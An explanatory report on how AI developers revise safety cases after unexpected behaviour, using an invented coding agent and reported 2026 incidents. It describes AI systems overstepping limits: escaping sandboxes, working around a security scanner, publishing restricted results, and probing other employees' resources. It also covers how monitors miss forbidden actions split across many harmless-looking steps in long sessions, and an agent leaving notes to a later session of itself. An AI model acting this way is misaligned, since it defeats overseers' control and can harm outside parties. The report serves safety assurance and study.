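# Updating a developer's safety case after unexpected behaviour of a deployed AI system

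## What a safety case claims and what counts as unexpected behaviour

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) credits the British nuclear industry with introducing the first formal safety cases in 1965. Until then, firms in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly shown that a system was safe by following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move away from this approach to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that rules gave firms little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Under a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a persuasive argument that it is safe. The developer writes the case,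 a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether the system may go ahead.

The method was developed for machines whose behaviour engineers specify in advance. Once they have validated an aircraft's control system against fixed requirements, the argument for its safety stays largely stable until the next design change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers instead train a system on a simple objective and discover afterwards what it can do, sometimes only once people are using it. When a system does something unforeseen, its developer has to decide how much of the safety argument still holds.

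### From the top claim to the evidence

Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a system. Evidence, such as test results or logs, establishes facts that a reader can trust. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Buhl and colleagues add two parts, an objective and a scope. The objective states what "safe enough" means, ideally as a number. Their example is a limit of one in ten million per year on the probability of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The scope states which version of the system the argument covers, with which safeguards, for which users and for how long.

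An invented example makes this concrete. A company sells a coding agent, an AI system that takes a programming task from a customer, reads the customer's code, writes and runs new code, and returns the result. Customers give it ten million tasks a year. The developer's main worry is that the agent will do something it has no permission to do, that the action will have effects outside the closed computing environment in which the agent runs (its sandbox), and that nobody will stop it. The top claim of the safety case is that this happens at most once in a hundred million tasks, or about once in ten years. It rests on three others:

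- **The permission claim.** The agent rarely acts outside its permissions: it tries to in at most 1 task in 10,000.
- **The sandbox claim.** The sandbox contains the agent: at most 1 in 100 of those attempts has any effect outside.
- **The monitor claim.** A monitor, a second program that reads the agent's actions and can halt them, catches 99% of the unauthorised actions that get past the sandbox.

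Multiplying 1/10,000 by 1/100 and again by 1/100 gives one in a hundred million, the figure in the top claim.

The developer has evidence for each claim. Before release it ran the agent on 200,000 test tasks and counted 12 attempts to exceed its permissions. Security testers tried 1,000 times to break out of the sandbox and succeeded three times. The developer then replayed 2,000 recorded unauthorised actions to the monitor, which missed 12. These results are slightly better than the claims require, but they support the claims only if several assumptions hold. Customers' tasks have to resemble the test tasks. The testers have to be at least as good at breaking out as the agent is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says of such exercises in general that a failed attack counts as evidence only if the attackers were capable and had good reason to try hard. Finally, the multiplication is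 valid only if the actions that get past the sandbox are no harder for the monitor to recognise than the 2,000 recorded ones.

A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if it holds up, removes the support for a claim or for the step from evidence to claim. If a month of customer logs shows the monitor missing one unauthorised action in five, that contradicts the monitor claim. A different problem arises if all 2,000 recorded actions came from sessions of a few minutes, while customers let the agent run for days. The monitor may still catch 99% of what it should, but the replay no longer gives much reason to believe it. Defeaters are a regular part of the method because, as Buhl and colleagues note, developers can almost never prove a claim with certainty; evidence gives reasons to believe it, and other facts may override them. A defeater can itself be overridden, for instance if the customer had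 approved the "missed" actions.

Some unexpected behaviour falls outside the safety case's scope. If the case covers only software development and a customer connects the agent to a hospital's live records, the agent's behaviour there contradicts none of the three claims. The developer is still accountable, because a safety case may need to show how the developer keeps people from using the system in ways the case does not cover.

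The same figures also determine what counts as unexpected. At ten million tasks a year, the developer should expect up to a thousand attempts to exceed permissions and up to ten that get past the sandbox. The safety case therefore allows for up to about twenty attempts a week, such as the agent trying to open a forbidden file, even though a log entry showing one may look alarming in a news story. Three thousand attempts in a year would be unexpected, and so would a single action of a kind that nobody had considered, such as the agent leaving instructions for a later session of itself.

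### Prediction, explanation and revision

After a surprise, people tend to ask whether the developer understood its system. It helps to split this into three questions: how probable the behaviour was under the developer's theory, what caused it, and whether the theory should now change. The theory is the set of beliefs about how the agent and its safeguards behave, which the developer uses to estimate figures such as 1 in 10,000. Here, a prediction is the probability of the behaviour under the theory before the event, an explanation is an account of the cause given afterwards, and a revision is a change to the claims, the probabilities attached to them or the theory itself.

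A developer can predict a behaviour without being able to explain it. Suppose that in testing the agent deletes files outside its working folder in one task in 50,000, and nobody finds out why. After release, the logs show the same rate. The permission claim still holds, because it is about how often the behaviour occurs and the predicted rate was right. But the developer doesn't know what would change that rate, so a new programming language or a longer kind of task could raise it without warning.

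OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The company later found part of the explanation, which was that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Training for this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. Staff also turned the observed failures into new evaluations and built a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging each action alone. They replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and then restored limited access. The original prediction of the model's behaviour had still failed, and forgotten instructions may not explain every unwanted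 action, since in one episode the model wrote in its reasoning that it was working around a security scanner.

The episode also provides a real example of a defeater for claims like the one about the coding agent's monitor. Each of the model's steps could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome that no one would have approved. If a developer had measured a monitor's performance on single actions, the result would have been accurate but a poor reason to rely on the monitor.

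The explanation for unexpected behaviour may also lie outside the AI system. If a technician had left the sandbox switched off for one customer, the resulting escape would reveal a lot about the company's procedures but perhaps little about the agent. People often dispute how much such an explanation settles. Anthropic disclosed in a filing with the US securities regulator, described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A partner's configuration error had left them connected to the internet, although their instructions indicated otherwise. The company's investigation found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic had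 told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, and had later walked that letter back. The error explains how the models could reach those systems, but a theory of how they behave must also address whether they would have stopped on recognising the systems as real.

Less obviously, a safety case can predict the rate of a behaviour correctly but be wrong about its cause. Suppose the coding agent exceeds its permissions in 1 task in 10,000, as claimed, and the developer had attributed this to misread instructions. An investigation then finds that the agent understands the limits and deliberately breaks them when they prevent it from finishing a task. The permission claim is still correct, so checking only the rates would not reveal the problem. But the developer needs to revise the theory behind the claim, because a monitor that catches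 mistakes may miss deliberate violations, and these might become more common as tasks get harder.

A developer is in the worst position when it neither predicted the behaviour nor can explain it. For example, an agent might contact an unknown server, and weeks of investigation might find no cause. The developer then has no known mechanism to help it work out which other claims in the safety case deserve doubt.

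In this report, "model" means the trained system, as it usually does in AI, and "revision" means changing what the developer believes. Statisticians and philosophers of science call a change of theory "model revision", but in AI that phrase sounds like retraining. Retraining and revision can happen separately. A developer can train the coding agent to stop deleting files without revising any of the developer's own beliefs, including whatever led it to overlook the problem. It can also conclude that its sandbox is weaker than it thought without changing the agent. Retraining also affects the safety case because it produces a somewhat different system, and test results from the old one may no longer apply.

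### Training, evaluation, internal use and public deployment

A company works with its AI system in four settings. In training, it shapes the system's behaviour, often by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. In evaluation, it tests the system under conditions it has arranged. In internal use, its own staff give the system real work, and in public deployment, customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups training and testing together as research. During training, while OpenAI is still unsure how the model will behave, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains broader access, OpenAI relies more on system-level controls and the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend). A claim about sandboxes therefore matters more in an argument about training than in one about a released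 product.

Many of the well-documented surprises of 2026 came from training, evaluation and internal use. In the best-known case, in July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that these arose in training and evaluation and involved unreleased models. On 20 September a model in training used a flaw in a network configuration to gain limited access to the internet. The halt in training and evaluation that followed lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic's four break-ins happened in evaluations, and a further report from October 2026, listed on Anthropic's *Alignment* page, covers unintended actions in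 evaluations and internal use. In a lawsuit covered by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI.

Such incidents show what is possible: one escape from a sandbox proves that a model of that ability can escape from a sandbox of that design, and a company that thought otherwise was wrong. If the coding agent runs in the same sandbox software, the claim about its sandbox is immediately in doubt, even though no customer has noticed anything. The evidence is weaker when the incident has less in common with the deployment. For example, an unreleased model may be more capable than the one on sale, and a cybersecurity evaluation elicits behaviour that few customers request.

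Fixed tests and adversarial audits are poor evidence of how often something happens in public use. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, reporting in December 2026 on an article by OpenAI, describes the limits of each method. Fixed tests let a company compare one generation of models with the next, but they cover only known risks in selected environments, and a model that passes may behave differently in use. Adversarial audits, in which AI agents search for failures, find problems that ordinary use and fixed tests miss, but their results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources and do not show how often failures occur in real work. Models can also detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Test results can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in use. In one OpenAI study, models that tended to reason more about how they were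 being judged heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases.

A lack of reported surprises in public deployment is also weak evidence unless someone is looking for them. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic concedes in its filing that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. Developers watch training runs and evaluations closely, which is probably partly why so many documented surprises come from them. For the coding agent, a year without a reported escape would be good evidence if the monitor had read every session, but much weaker evidence if it had read one in ten.

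### How far developers have safety cases

When researchers began writing about safety cases for advanced AI, full ones were an ambition. In 2024 AISI judged that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the day that would cover risks such as loss of human control, so it set out to produce sketches instead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, still calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. It also says developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover only that kind of training, and The Indian Express noted that they leave out internal and external deployment.

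By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as routine. It said that this new process and stricter requirements for evidence were slowing its releases. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company told the press that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) quotes an OpenAI announcement promising safety case documentation to Transluce, an outside assessor and one of four organisations the company engaged that month. These statements go further than what the company was saying in September. However, the rule about research jobs does not cover products in customers' hands, and requiring an approved safety case does not show that its argument is good.

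Anthropic publishes risk reports, which are similar in form to safety cases. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned models in high-stakes settings on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely. This claim rests on four narrower ones, drawn from experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the models' own training and an assessment of their alignment. The report then lists limitations, several of which are potential defeaters, though it does not call them that. For example, the models might hide more ability than Anthropic believes, or recognise evaluations more often. The headings express confidence in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which makes it harder to judge afterwards how far an incident departed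 from the prediction.

Anthropic also let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, review that part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

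Writers on safety cases agree that a case should continue after the decision to release. Feakins and colleagues criticise the AI literature on this point. They argue that engineers in other fields maintain a safety case from the first design until the system goes out of service, while work on frontier AI has concentrated on the moment of deployment and on the developer having found no problems by then. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument for its safety.

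Buhl and colleagues want the developer to treat the case as a living document after release, track whether its figures hold up in use, and decide in advance which conditions would require an update. Updates could come at regular intervals, after triggers such as a new way round the safeguards, or both. This proposal leaves each developer to choose the conditions and doesn't settle how large an update should be. The developer could repair the one claim that failed, lower confidence in the whole case in proportion to the evidence, or stop relying on the case until someone rebuilds it.

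## The first view: repair the claim that failed

On the local-repair view, a developer changes only the claim that failed and whatever depends on it. This suits the way engineers write safety cases, because a structured argument records which evidence supports which claim, so the developer can look up what an unexpected event affects. If the coding agent's monitor misses an unauthorised action, the 1,000 attempts to break out of the sandbox are as informative as they were before. Repeating them would take time and provide no evidence about the monitor.

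The limits of testing also support this view. Kelly and McDermid observe in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that engineers usually write a safety case before the system has run, using estimates of how it will behave, so they almost inevitably have to update it once they have operating experience. OpenAI argues similarly that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything an AI model will do. It therefore starts with limited, monitored access to find remaining failures before giving more people access. If each failure found this way voided the entire safety case, a developer would lose much of the benefit of looking early, and its staff would have a reason to look less hard.

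### Tracing a failure through the argument

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) coined the term "dynamic safety case" for a safety case that engineers amend as data come in from the running system. Indicators usually link the data to the case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, defines a safety performance indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold and tied to a particular claim.

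Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the claim is false if the measurement crosses the threshold, but can also be false when the measurement looks fine. This could happen, for example, because nobody has discovered the monitor's misses. The standard doesn't allow a developer to rely only on lagging indicators, which count accidents and other events that have already happened. The developer also needs leading indicators, such as how often a backup system switches on unexpectedly.

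Once an indicator shows a problem, someone has to work out what else in the safety case is affected. Kelly and McDermid developed a procedure for this after Rolls-Royce safety engineers told them how hard it was to follow a change through long, poorly structured documents. It has five steps:

1. **Recognise the challenge.** The developer collects operating data routinely and asks whether they contradict anything in the case. Some challenges are easy to overlook. A railway's safety case may assume that drivers respond to a warning buzzer, but if it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking.
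2. **Locate it in the argument.** The developer identifies the item that the data contradict. This could be a safety requirement, a piece of evidence or a stated condition of use.
3. **Trace the dependent claims.** A flawed piece of evidence casts doubt on each claim above it that relies on it, possibly up to the top claim. A false assumption about the conditions of use spreads further, because it also affects every claim made under that assumption. The tracing is deliberately pessimistic. An engineer then decides which of the claims really are damaged and writes down the reasons for leaving the others alone.
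4. **Choose a recovery.** The developer can weaken the requirement, narrow the conditions of use, find new evidence or change the design. Any of these may damage another part of the argument, so the developer traces its effects as well.
5. **Rebuild from the top.** The developer starts with the highest damaged claim and works down until every claim again rests on evidence.

Kelly and McDermid apply this to the control system of a nuclear reactor, which has to respond within five seconds. Tests support the claim that it does, and so does a separate analysis of the program code, which puts the slowest response at 2.7 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the software that performed the analysis. The 2.7-second figure loses its support, but the tests still back the five-second claim. The engineers could accept the weaker argument, but Kelly and McDermid think it is probably more effective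 to correct the software and repeat the analysis. If the new result were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would change only that figure and keep the five-second claim. Kelly and McDermid compare the margin between the figure and the five-second limit to a crumple zone, because it absorbs the damage before the claims above are affected.

Local repair suits the reactor case well because the engineers know the cause, they can redo the work with little effort, and the reactor itself has not changed.

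Tracing also doesn't show how much more dangerous the system has become. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, show how to calculate this, using invented figures for an aircraft that taxis by itself. One of its safeguards disengages the camera-based steering when the steering becomes unreliable. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests (75%). In operation it then fails 4 times in 10 taxi runs, which lowers its combined success rate to 30 in 42 (71%). The failures also suggest that runway markings are obscured more often than the developer assumed, so that estimate rises from 5% to 6.7%. With every other figure unchanged, the probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway increases from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, which is still in the same risk category.

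If the operator then relaxes a second safeguard, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, which is fifteen times the original figure and above the permitted limit. This can happen before any aircraft has left the runway. A developer that makes a series of small, individually reasonable repairs therefore has to recalculate the total risk each time.

Pooling old and new results can hide a recent problem behind a long record of success. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use the example of software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. It found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in testing, so a few misses on the road would barely change its average. Their rule lowers confidence in a claim, and in the higher-level claims that depend on it, as soon as an indicator crosses its threshold. They acknowledge that this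 departs from standard probability theory and say they put a quick response to danger ahead of exactness.

### Repairing the coding agent's safety case

Suppose the coding agent's developer attaches an indicator to each of its three claims. Each month the developer measures how often the agent attempts something unauthorised, how many of these attempts have an effect outside the sandbox, and how many the monitor misses. Staff count the misses by later running a slower, more thorough check over the logs.

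In the fourth month, customers give the agent about 830,000 tasks. The check finds 80 unauthorised attempts, which is within the rate that the permission claim allows. None had any effect outside the sandbox. But the monitor missed 16 of the 80, or one in five, when the claim about the monitor allows one in a hundred. With this miss rate, the estimated rate of unstopped actions rises from one in a hundred million tasks to one in five million. At ten million tasks a year, the developer should expect two such actions a year instead of one every ten years. The top claim has failed, even though no customer has been harmed.

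The developer next looks at where the misses occurred. Of the 80 attempts, 55 came from short sessions, and the monitor caught them all. All 16 misses were among the other 25, which came from sessions that lasted many hours. In these long sessions the agent had spread a forbidden action over many steps, each of which looked harmless. The developer had tested the monitor on 2,000 recorded actions, all from sessions of a few minutes. Those tests still support the monitor claim, but only for short sessions.

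The quickest repair is to narrow the conditions of use. If the developer limits sessions to an hour, the old evidence covers everything that customers can do, and the top claim holds again. Ratiu and colleagues describe equivalent measures for self-driving vehicles, from lowering speeds and excluding areas to grounding the whole fleet. Customers who need long sessions will object, so the developer also builds a second monitor that reads each session as a whole. To be 95% confident that this monitor catches at least 99% of unauthorised actions, the developer has to test it on about 300 such actions from long sessions without a miss. Customers' sessions have produced only 25, so the developer will have to stage the rest, and will probably model them on those 25.

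When the new monitor detects something suspicious, it pauses the session and asks the customer whether to continue. The safety case now also depends on customers reading these warnings, and they may learn to dismiss them, like the train drivers. The developer therefore needs a further indicator, such as the share of warnings that customers dismiss within a few seconds.

The 200,000 test tasks behind the permission claim may also have been short, which would give them the same weakness as the monitor's test. The diagram of the argument won't show this. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that their method records how evidence supports claims but not how one piece of evidence depends on another. Engineers have to find these dependencies by other means before they start tracing.

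### OpenAI's repair of its long-running model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described a detailed real example of this kind of repair. The incident involved its long-running internal model, which had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out.

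In one internal evaluation, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published results that it had been instructed to share only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but outsiders had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public competition cite it. Even a failure in limited, monitored use can have effects that the developer cannot reverse.

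The company's response roughly follows the five steps. Monitored use revealed the failures, which cast doubt on the evaluations and the safeguards for single actions that OpenAI had relied on. While access was paused, OpenAI worked on both and trained the model to remember instructions better. It built evaluations from the failures so that its tests would resemble real use in the kind and length of task. The new monitor follows a whole run and can pause the run and alert the user, who may let the work continue after a false alarm. Users can now also inspect long sessions more easily.

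When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones had, and the company judged all the missed actions to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored, without a good reason, other computing resources assigned to the employee it was working for, and tried but failed to get into some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Several weeks after restoring limited access, the company reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often.

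OpenAI did more than the minimum, which would have been to close the hole in the sandbox and block the particular trick the model had used to get past a scanner. It changed how its safeguards judge behaviour, which should also help against tricks the model has not yet tried. Pausing access was compatible with local repair, because a developer can stop using a system while it fixes one part of its safety case.

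However, OpenAI's account is not a safety case. It lists what the company changed, but not which other beliefs about the model it re-examined and kept. Kelly and McDermid ask engineers to record their reasons for leaving a claim unchanged. Without such a record, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI checked a belief and found it sound or never checked it.

### Whether the repair works for new failures

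When a developer builds an evaluation from known failures and then improves the system until it passes, passing may show only that the system handles those failures. The coding agent's developer could adjust its new monitor until it catches all 16 missed actions and still know little about how well it would catch others. The usual precaution is to build the repair from some of the incidents and reserve the rest for the final test only. Incidents that occur after the repair are an even better test. OpenAI does not say whether the situations it replayed were separate from those used to develop the new evaluations and monitor.

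Replays are also harder to interpret than ordinary tests. OpenAI notes that the model may not repeat the unwanted action, because its behaviour is partly random and the company could not reconstruct each situation perfectly. An uneventful replay might mean that the repair worked or only that the model happened to behave well that time. Suppose the coding agent's developer replays 20 incidents, the agent misbehaves again in 12, and the monitor catches 11. The monitor's success rate is then 11 out of 12, although 19 of the 20 replays ended without an unnoticed violation. The randomness also helps, because it tests the monitor on variations of the original incident rather than exact copies. OpenAI gives no numbers for the comparison, so readers do not know how many unwanted actions occurred in the replays or what share of them the safeguards caught.

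A broader objection is that even a successful repair may leave the cause in place. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi doubts that forgetfulness explains why a model would search for a way out of its sandbox. He thinks the model puts its goal ahead of its instructions, and that OpenAI has mostly improved its ability to catch the attempts. He still considers all four changes worthwhile, and praises OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour. He accepts monitoring as one layer of defence for a model that is otherwise plausibly aligned, but expects it to fail as the main one once models become more capable and more strategic. He also complains that OpenAI does not explain why the old system noticed the behaviour only afterwards, or how the new one will catch behaviour nobody anticipated.

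For the coding agent, this objection matters most to the permission claim. A better monitor can restore the monitor claim regardless of why the agent broke the rules. But if the agent deliberately breaks rules that obstruct its task, it may try to break them more often as customers give it harder work. The developer would then have repaired the monitor claim while the cause of the failure was undermining the permission claim.

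OpenAI says that when its models improved on evaluations built from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in use. This is the right kind of evidence to address the worry that the company has fixed only known failures, because real work presents situations that the evaluations do not contain. If the improvement carried over to those situations, the evaluations must have measured something more general than the original incidents.

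But the published support for this claim is thin. OpenAI states it in a single sentence and does not give the rates of misbehaviour before and after, the number of runs or a definition of "safer". It also reports no check by anyone outside the company. OpenAI had also changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls in the same period. Misbehaviour might have declined because of any of these changes, or because staff who knew about the incidents gave the model different work.

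The absence of serious circumventions since access resumed is somewhat more specific evidence, but its strength depends on how much people used the model. If nothing serious happened in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000. After 30,000 such runs, it would probably be below 1 in 10,000, the limit in the coding agent's permission claim. OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs, and access was limited.

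The count also includes only what OpenAI noticed. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month later, reports that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. The monitoring had not covered every training or other run in which a model used tools, and OpenAI extended it after the Hugging Face incident. This gap probably matters little for the restored internal access, which was among the things OpenAI watched most closely, but it matters more for conclusions about how such models behave in general. Overall, OpenAI has given reasonable though unquantified evidence that its new safeguards catch more failures of the kind it had already seen, but only weak evidence that the model became safer in other respects.

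### When the repair changes the AI system

OpenAI trained its model further as part of the repair. Unlike adding a monitor, retraining changes the AI system itself, which makes it harder to keep the rest of a safety case unchanged. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues point out in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023) that developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a system. They say current practice therefore requires a full reassessment and a new safety case after each change.

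Picardi and colleagues would like the amount of work to be proportionate to the change. They draw on transfer learning, in which developers freeze large parts of a neural network and retrain only the remaining layers. A developer might similarly keep the parts of the safety case that concern the frozen layers and the old training data, and reassess the rest. Picardi and colleagues concede that they do not yet have a strategy for assuring a partly retrained system. They therefore argue for finding a method of local repair after retraining, but do not yet offer one that developers can rely on.

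If the coding agent's developer retrains the agent to respect its permissions, it should at least run the 200,000 test tasks again. It would also have to check whether the agent has become better at escaping the sandbox, because the sandbox claim assumes that the human testers are at least as good at escaping as the agent. Only evidence about parts the training did not change, such as how quickly the monitor can halt a session, carries over without further work.

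Ratiu and colleagues also propose a second layer of indicators to monitor whether a developer's repairs are working. One triggers when the same threshold is crossed again after a repair, and another when investigators can't find a conclusive cause. A third triggers when actual losses occur while all the indicators on the lower-level claims look normal, which means that the developer was not measuring the right things. Ratiu and colleagues don't say how many such signals a developer should tolerate, but if restrictions on use fail to prevent further violations, they call for tighter restrictions immediately, up to taking the entire fleet out of service.

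## The second view: revise in proportion to the evidence

Replacing a faulty monitor restores the claim about the monitor, but the developer still doesn't know how far to trust its other beliefs about the coding agent. On the graded-revision view, an unexpected event should lower confidence in the whole safety case by an amount that depends on how much better some other theory predicted the event. The drop can be close to nothing, or large enough for a single event to overturn a theory the developer was 95% sure of.

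### Comparing two theories

Suppose the developer still attributes the agent's violations to misread instructions, and a rival theory is that the agent deliberately breaks rules that obstruct its task. One month, the logs contain a note that the agent left for a later session of itself, describing how to get into a folder that the customer had closed to it. The probability of finding such a note in a given month was 0.001 under the developer's theory and 0.1 under the rival theory. Both figures are invented, and a real developer would have to estimate them from tests or expert judgement.

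Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each theory after the event. With R for the rival, D for the developer's theory and E for the event, it reads:

P(R given E) = P(R) × P(E given R) ÷ P(E)

P(D given E) = P(D) × P(E given D) ÷ P(E)

P(E), the overall probability of the event, is awkward to estimate, but it appears in both lines. Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes it:

P(R given E) ÷ P(D given E) = [P(R) ÷ P(D)] × [P(E given R) ÷ P(E given D)]

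The left-hand side is the odds on the rival after the event (the posterior odds). The first bracket is the odds before the event (the prior odds), and the second is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the event is under the rival. For the note, the Bayes factor is 0.1 ÷ 0.001, or 100.

If the developer had given the rival a probability of 5%, the prior odds were 5 to 95. Multiplying by 100 gives 500 to 95, which is a probability of 84%. Counting gives the same answer. Among 100,000 developers in this position, 5,000 would have an agent that breaks rules deliberately and 95,000 would have one that only makes mistakes. In a given month, 500 of the first group and 95 of the second would find a note. Of those 595 developers, 500, or 84%, would have the agent that breaks rules deliberately.

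The same note moves other developers by different amounts:

| Probability of the rival before the note | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | about 1 to 10 | 9% | 9 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | about 5 to 1 | 84% | 79 |
| 9% | 1 to 10 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 82 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 25 to 1 | 96% | 76 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 49 |

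Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. If the note had a probability of one in a million under the developer's theory and one in ten thousand under the rival, the Bayes factor would still be 100 and the table would not change. An extremely improbable event can therefore provide no evidence for either theory. Suppose the agent names a temporary file with a random string of twenty characters. That string was equally improbable under both theories, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the developer should not change its beliefs. People who argue from the strangeness of an incident often show that it was improbable under the developer's theory without asking whether it was more probable under any other.

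Months without a note are also evidence, and they favour the developer's theory. The probability of such a month is 0.999 under the developer's theory and 0.9 under the rival, which gives a Bayes factor of about 0.9 for the rival. One quiet month lowers the rival's probability from 5% to 4.5%, and twelve lower it to 1.5%. If the note turns up after that year, the rival still rises to 60%, instead of the 84% it would have reached without the quiet months. A good record reduces the revision in this way only if somebody was reading the logs throughout and customers were using the agent in roughly the same way.

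A second note would multiply the odds by 100 again only if it were fresh evidence. If the agent had copied the first note into another project, multiplying again would count the same event twice.

### How much doubt the developer already had

The last column of the table rises and then falls. A developer that thought the rival nearly impossible changes its estimate little, because multiplying odds of 1 to 999 by 100 still leaves them low. A developer that gave the rival an even chance changes its estimate less than the one that gave it 5%, because it had already accounted for most of the doubt before the note appeared.

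If p is the prior probability of the rival hypothesis and B is the Bayes factor in its favour, its probability after the event is Bp ÷ (1 + (B − 1)p), and subtracting p gives the rise. Setting the derivative of the rise to zero shows that it is largest when p = 1 ÷ (1 + √B). For a Bayes factor of 100, that prior is 1 in 11, or about 9%, and the event raises it to 10 in 11. The prior that gives the largest rise moves towards 50% as the evidence weakens (it is 33% for a Bayes factor of 4) and towards zero as the evidence strengthens.

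A developer may revise its safety case only slightly after a surprise because it was so sure of its theory that one incident hardly counts against it, or because it had doubted the theory all along and built its safeguards accordingly. An outsider who sees only the small revision can't tell which reason applies unless the developer recorded its doubt beforehand.

Doubt also matters within a single theory, when the developer is unsure of a rate. Suppose two developers each estimate that a safeguard fails once in 1,000 trials. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), whose mean is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). It is equivalent to having already seen *a* failures and *b* successes, so updating it only requires adding the new counts. One developer holds Beta(1, 999), which represents very little experience, and the other holds Beta(100, 99900),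 which represents a hundred times as much. Both distributions have a mean of 0.001, and both developers would put the chance of seeing a failure in the next ten trials at about 1%.

Then each developer sees one failure in ten. The first developer's distribution becomes Beta(2, 1008), with a mean of 0.00198, nearly double its earlier estimate. The second developer's becomes Beta(101, 99909), with a mean of 0.00101. They made the same prediction and were equally surprised, but the first should revise about a hundred times as much as the second, so how surprising an event was does not by itself determine how far to revise.

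The figures assume that the old and new trials are of the same kind. If the second developer's 100,000 trials all came from short sessions and the failure came from a long one, the developer should not count those trials in full. If it gives each old trial a hundredth of its original weight, Beta(100, 99900) becomes Beta(1, 999), and the failure doubles its estimate, as it did for the first developer. Much of the argument over a surprise is about this weight, because developers usually have plenty of test results but have to work out how many of them apply.

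### From belief to risk

A board deciding whether to keep the coding agent on sale needs the probability of serious harm, which is much rarer than unstopped actions because most of those would do little damage. Suppose the probability of serious harm in the coming year is 1 in a million if the agent only makes mistakes, and 1 in 1,000 if it deliberately looks for ways past its limits. The total risk is the sum of these two figures, each weighted by the probability of its theory. For the developer with a 5% doubt, the total was 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 before the note, or about 0.00005. After the note, it is 0.16 × 0.000001 + 0.84 × 0.001, or about 0.00084.

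| Probability of the rival before the note | Risk before | Risk after | Risk has grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000002 | 0.000092 | 46 times |
| 5% | 0.00005 | 0.00084 | 16 times |
| 20% | 0.0002 | 0.00096 | 5 times |

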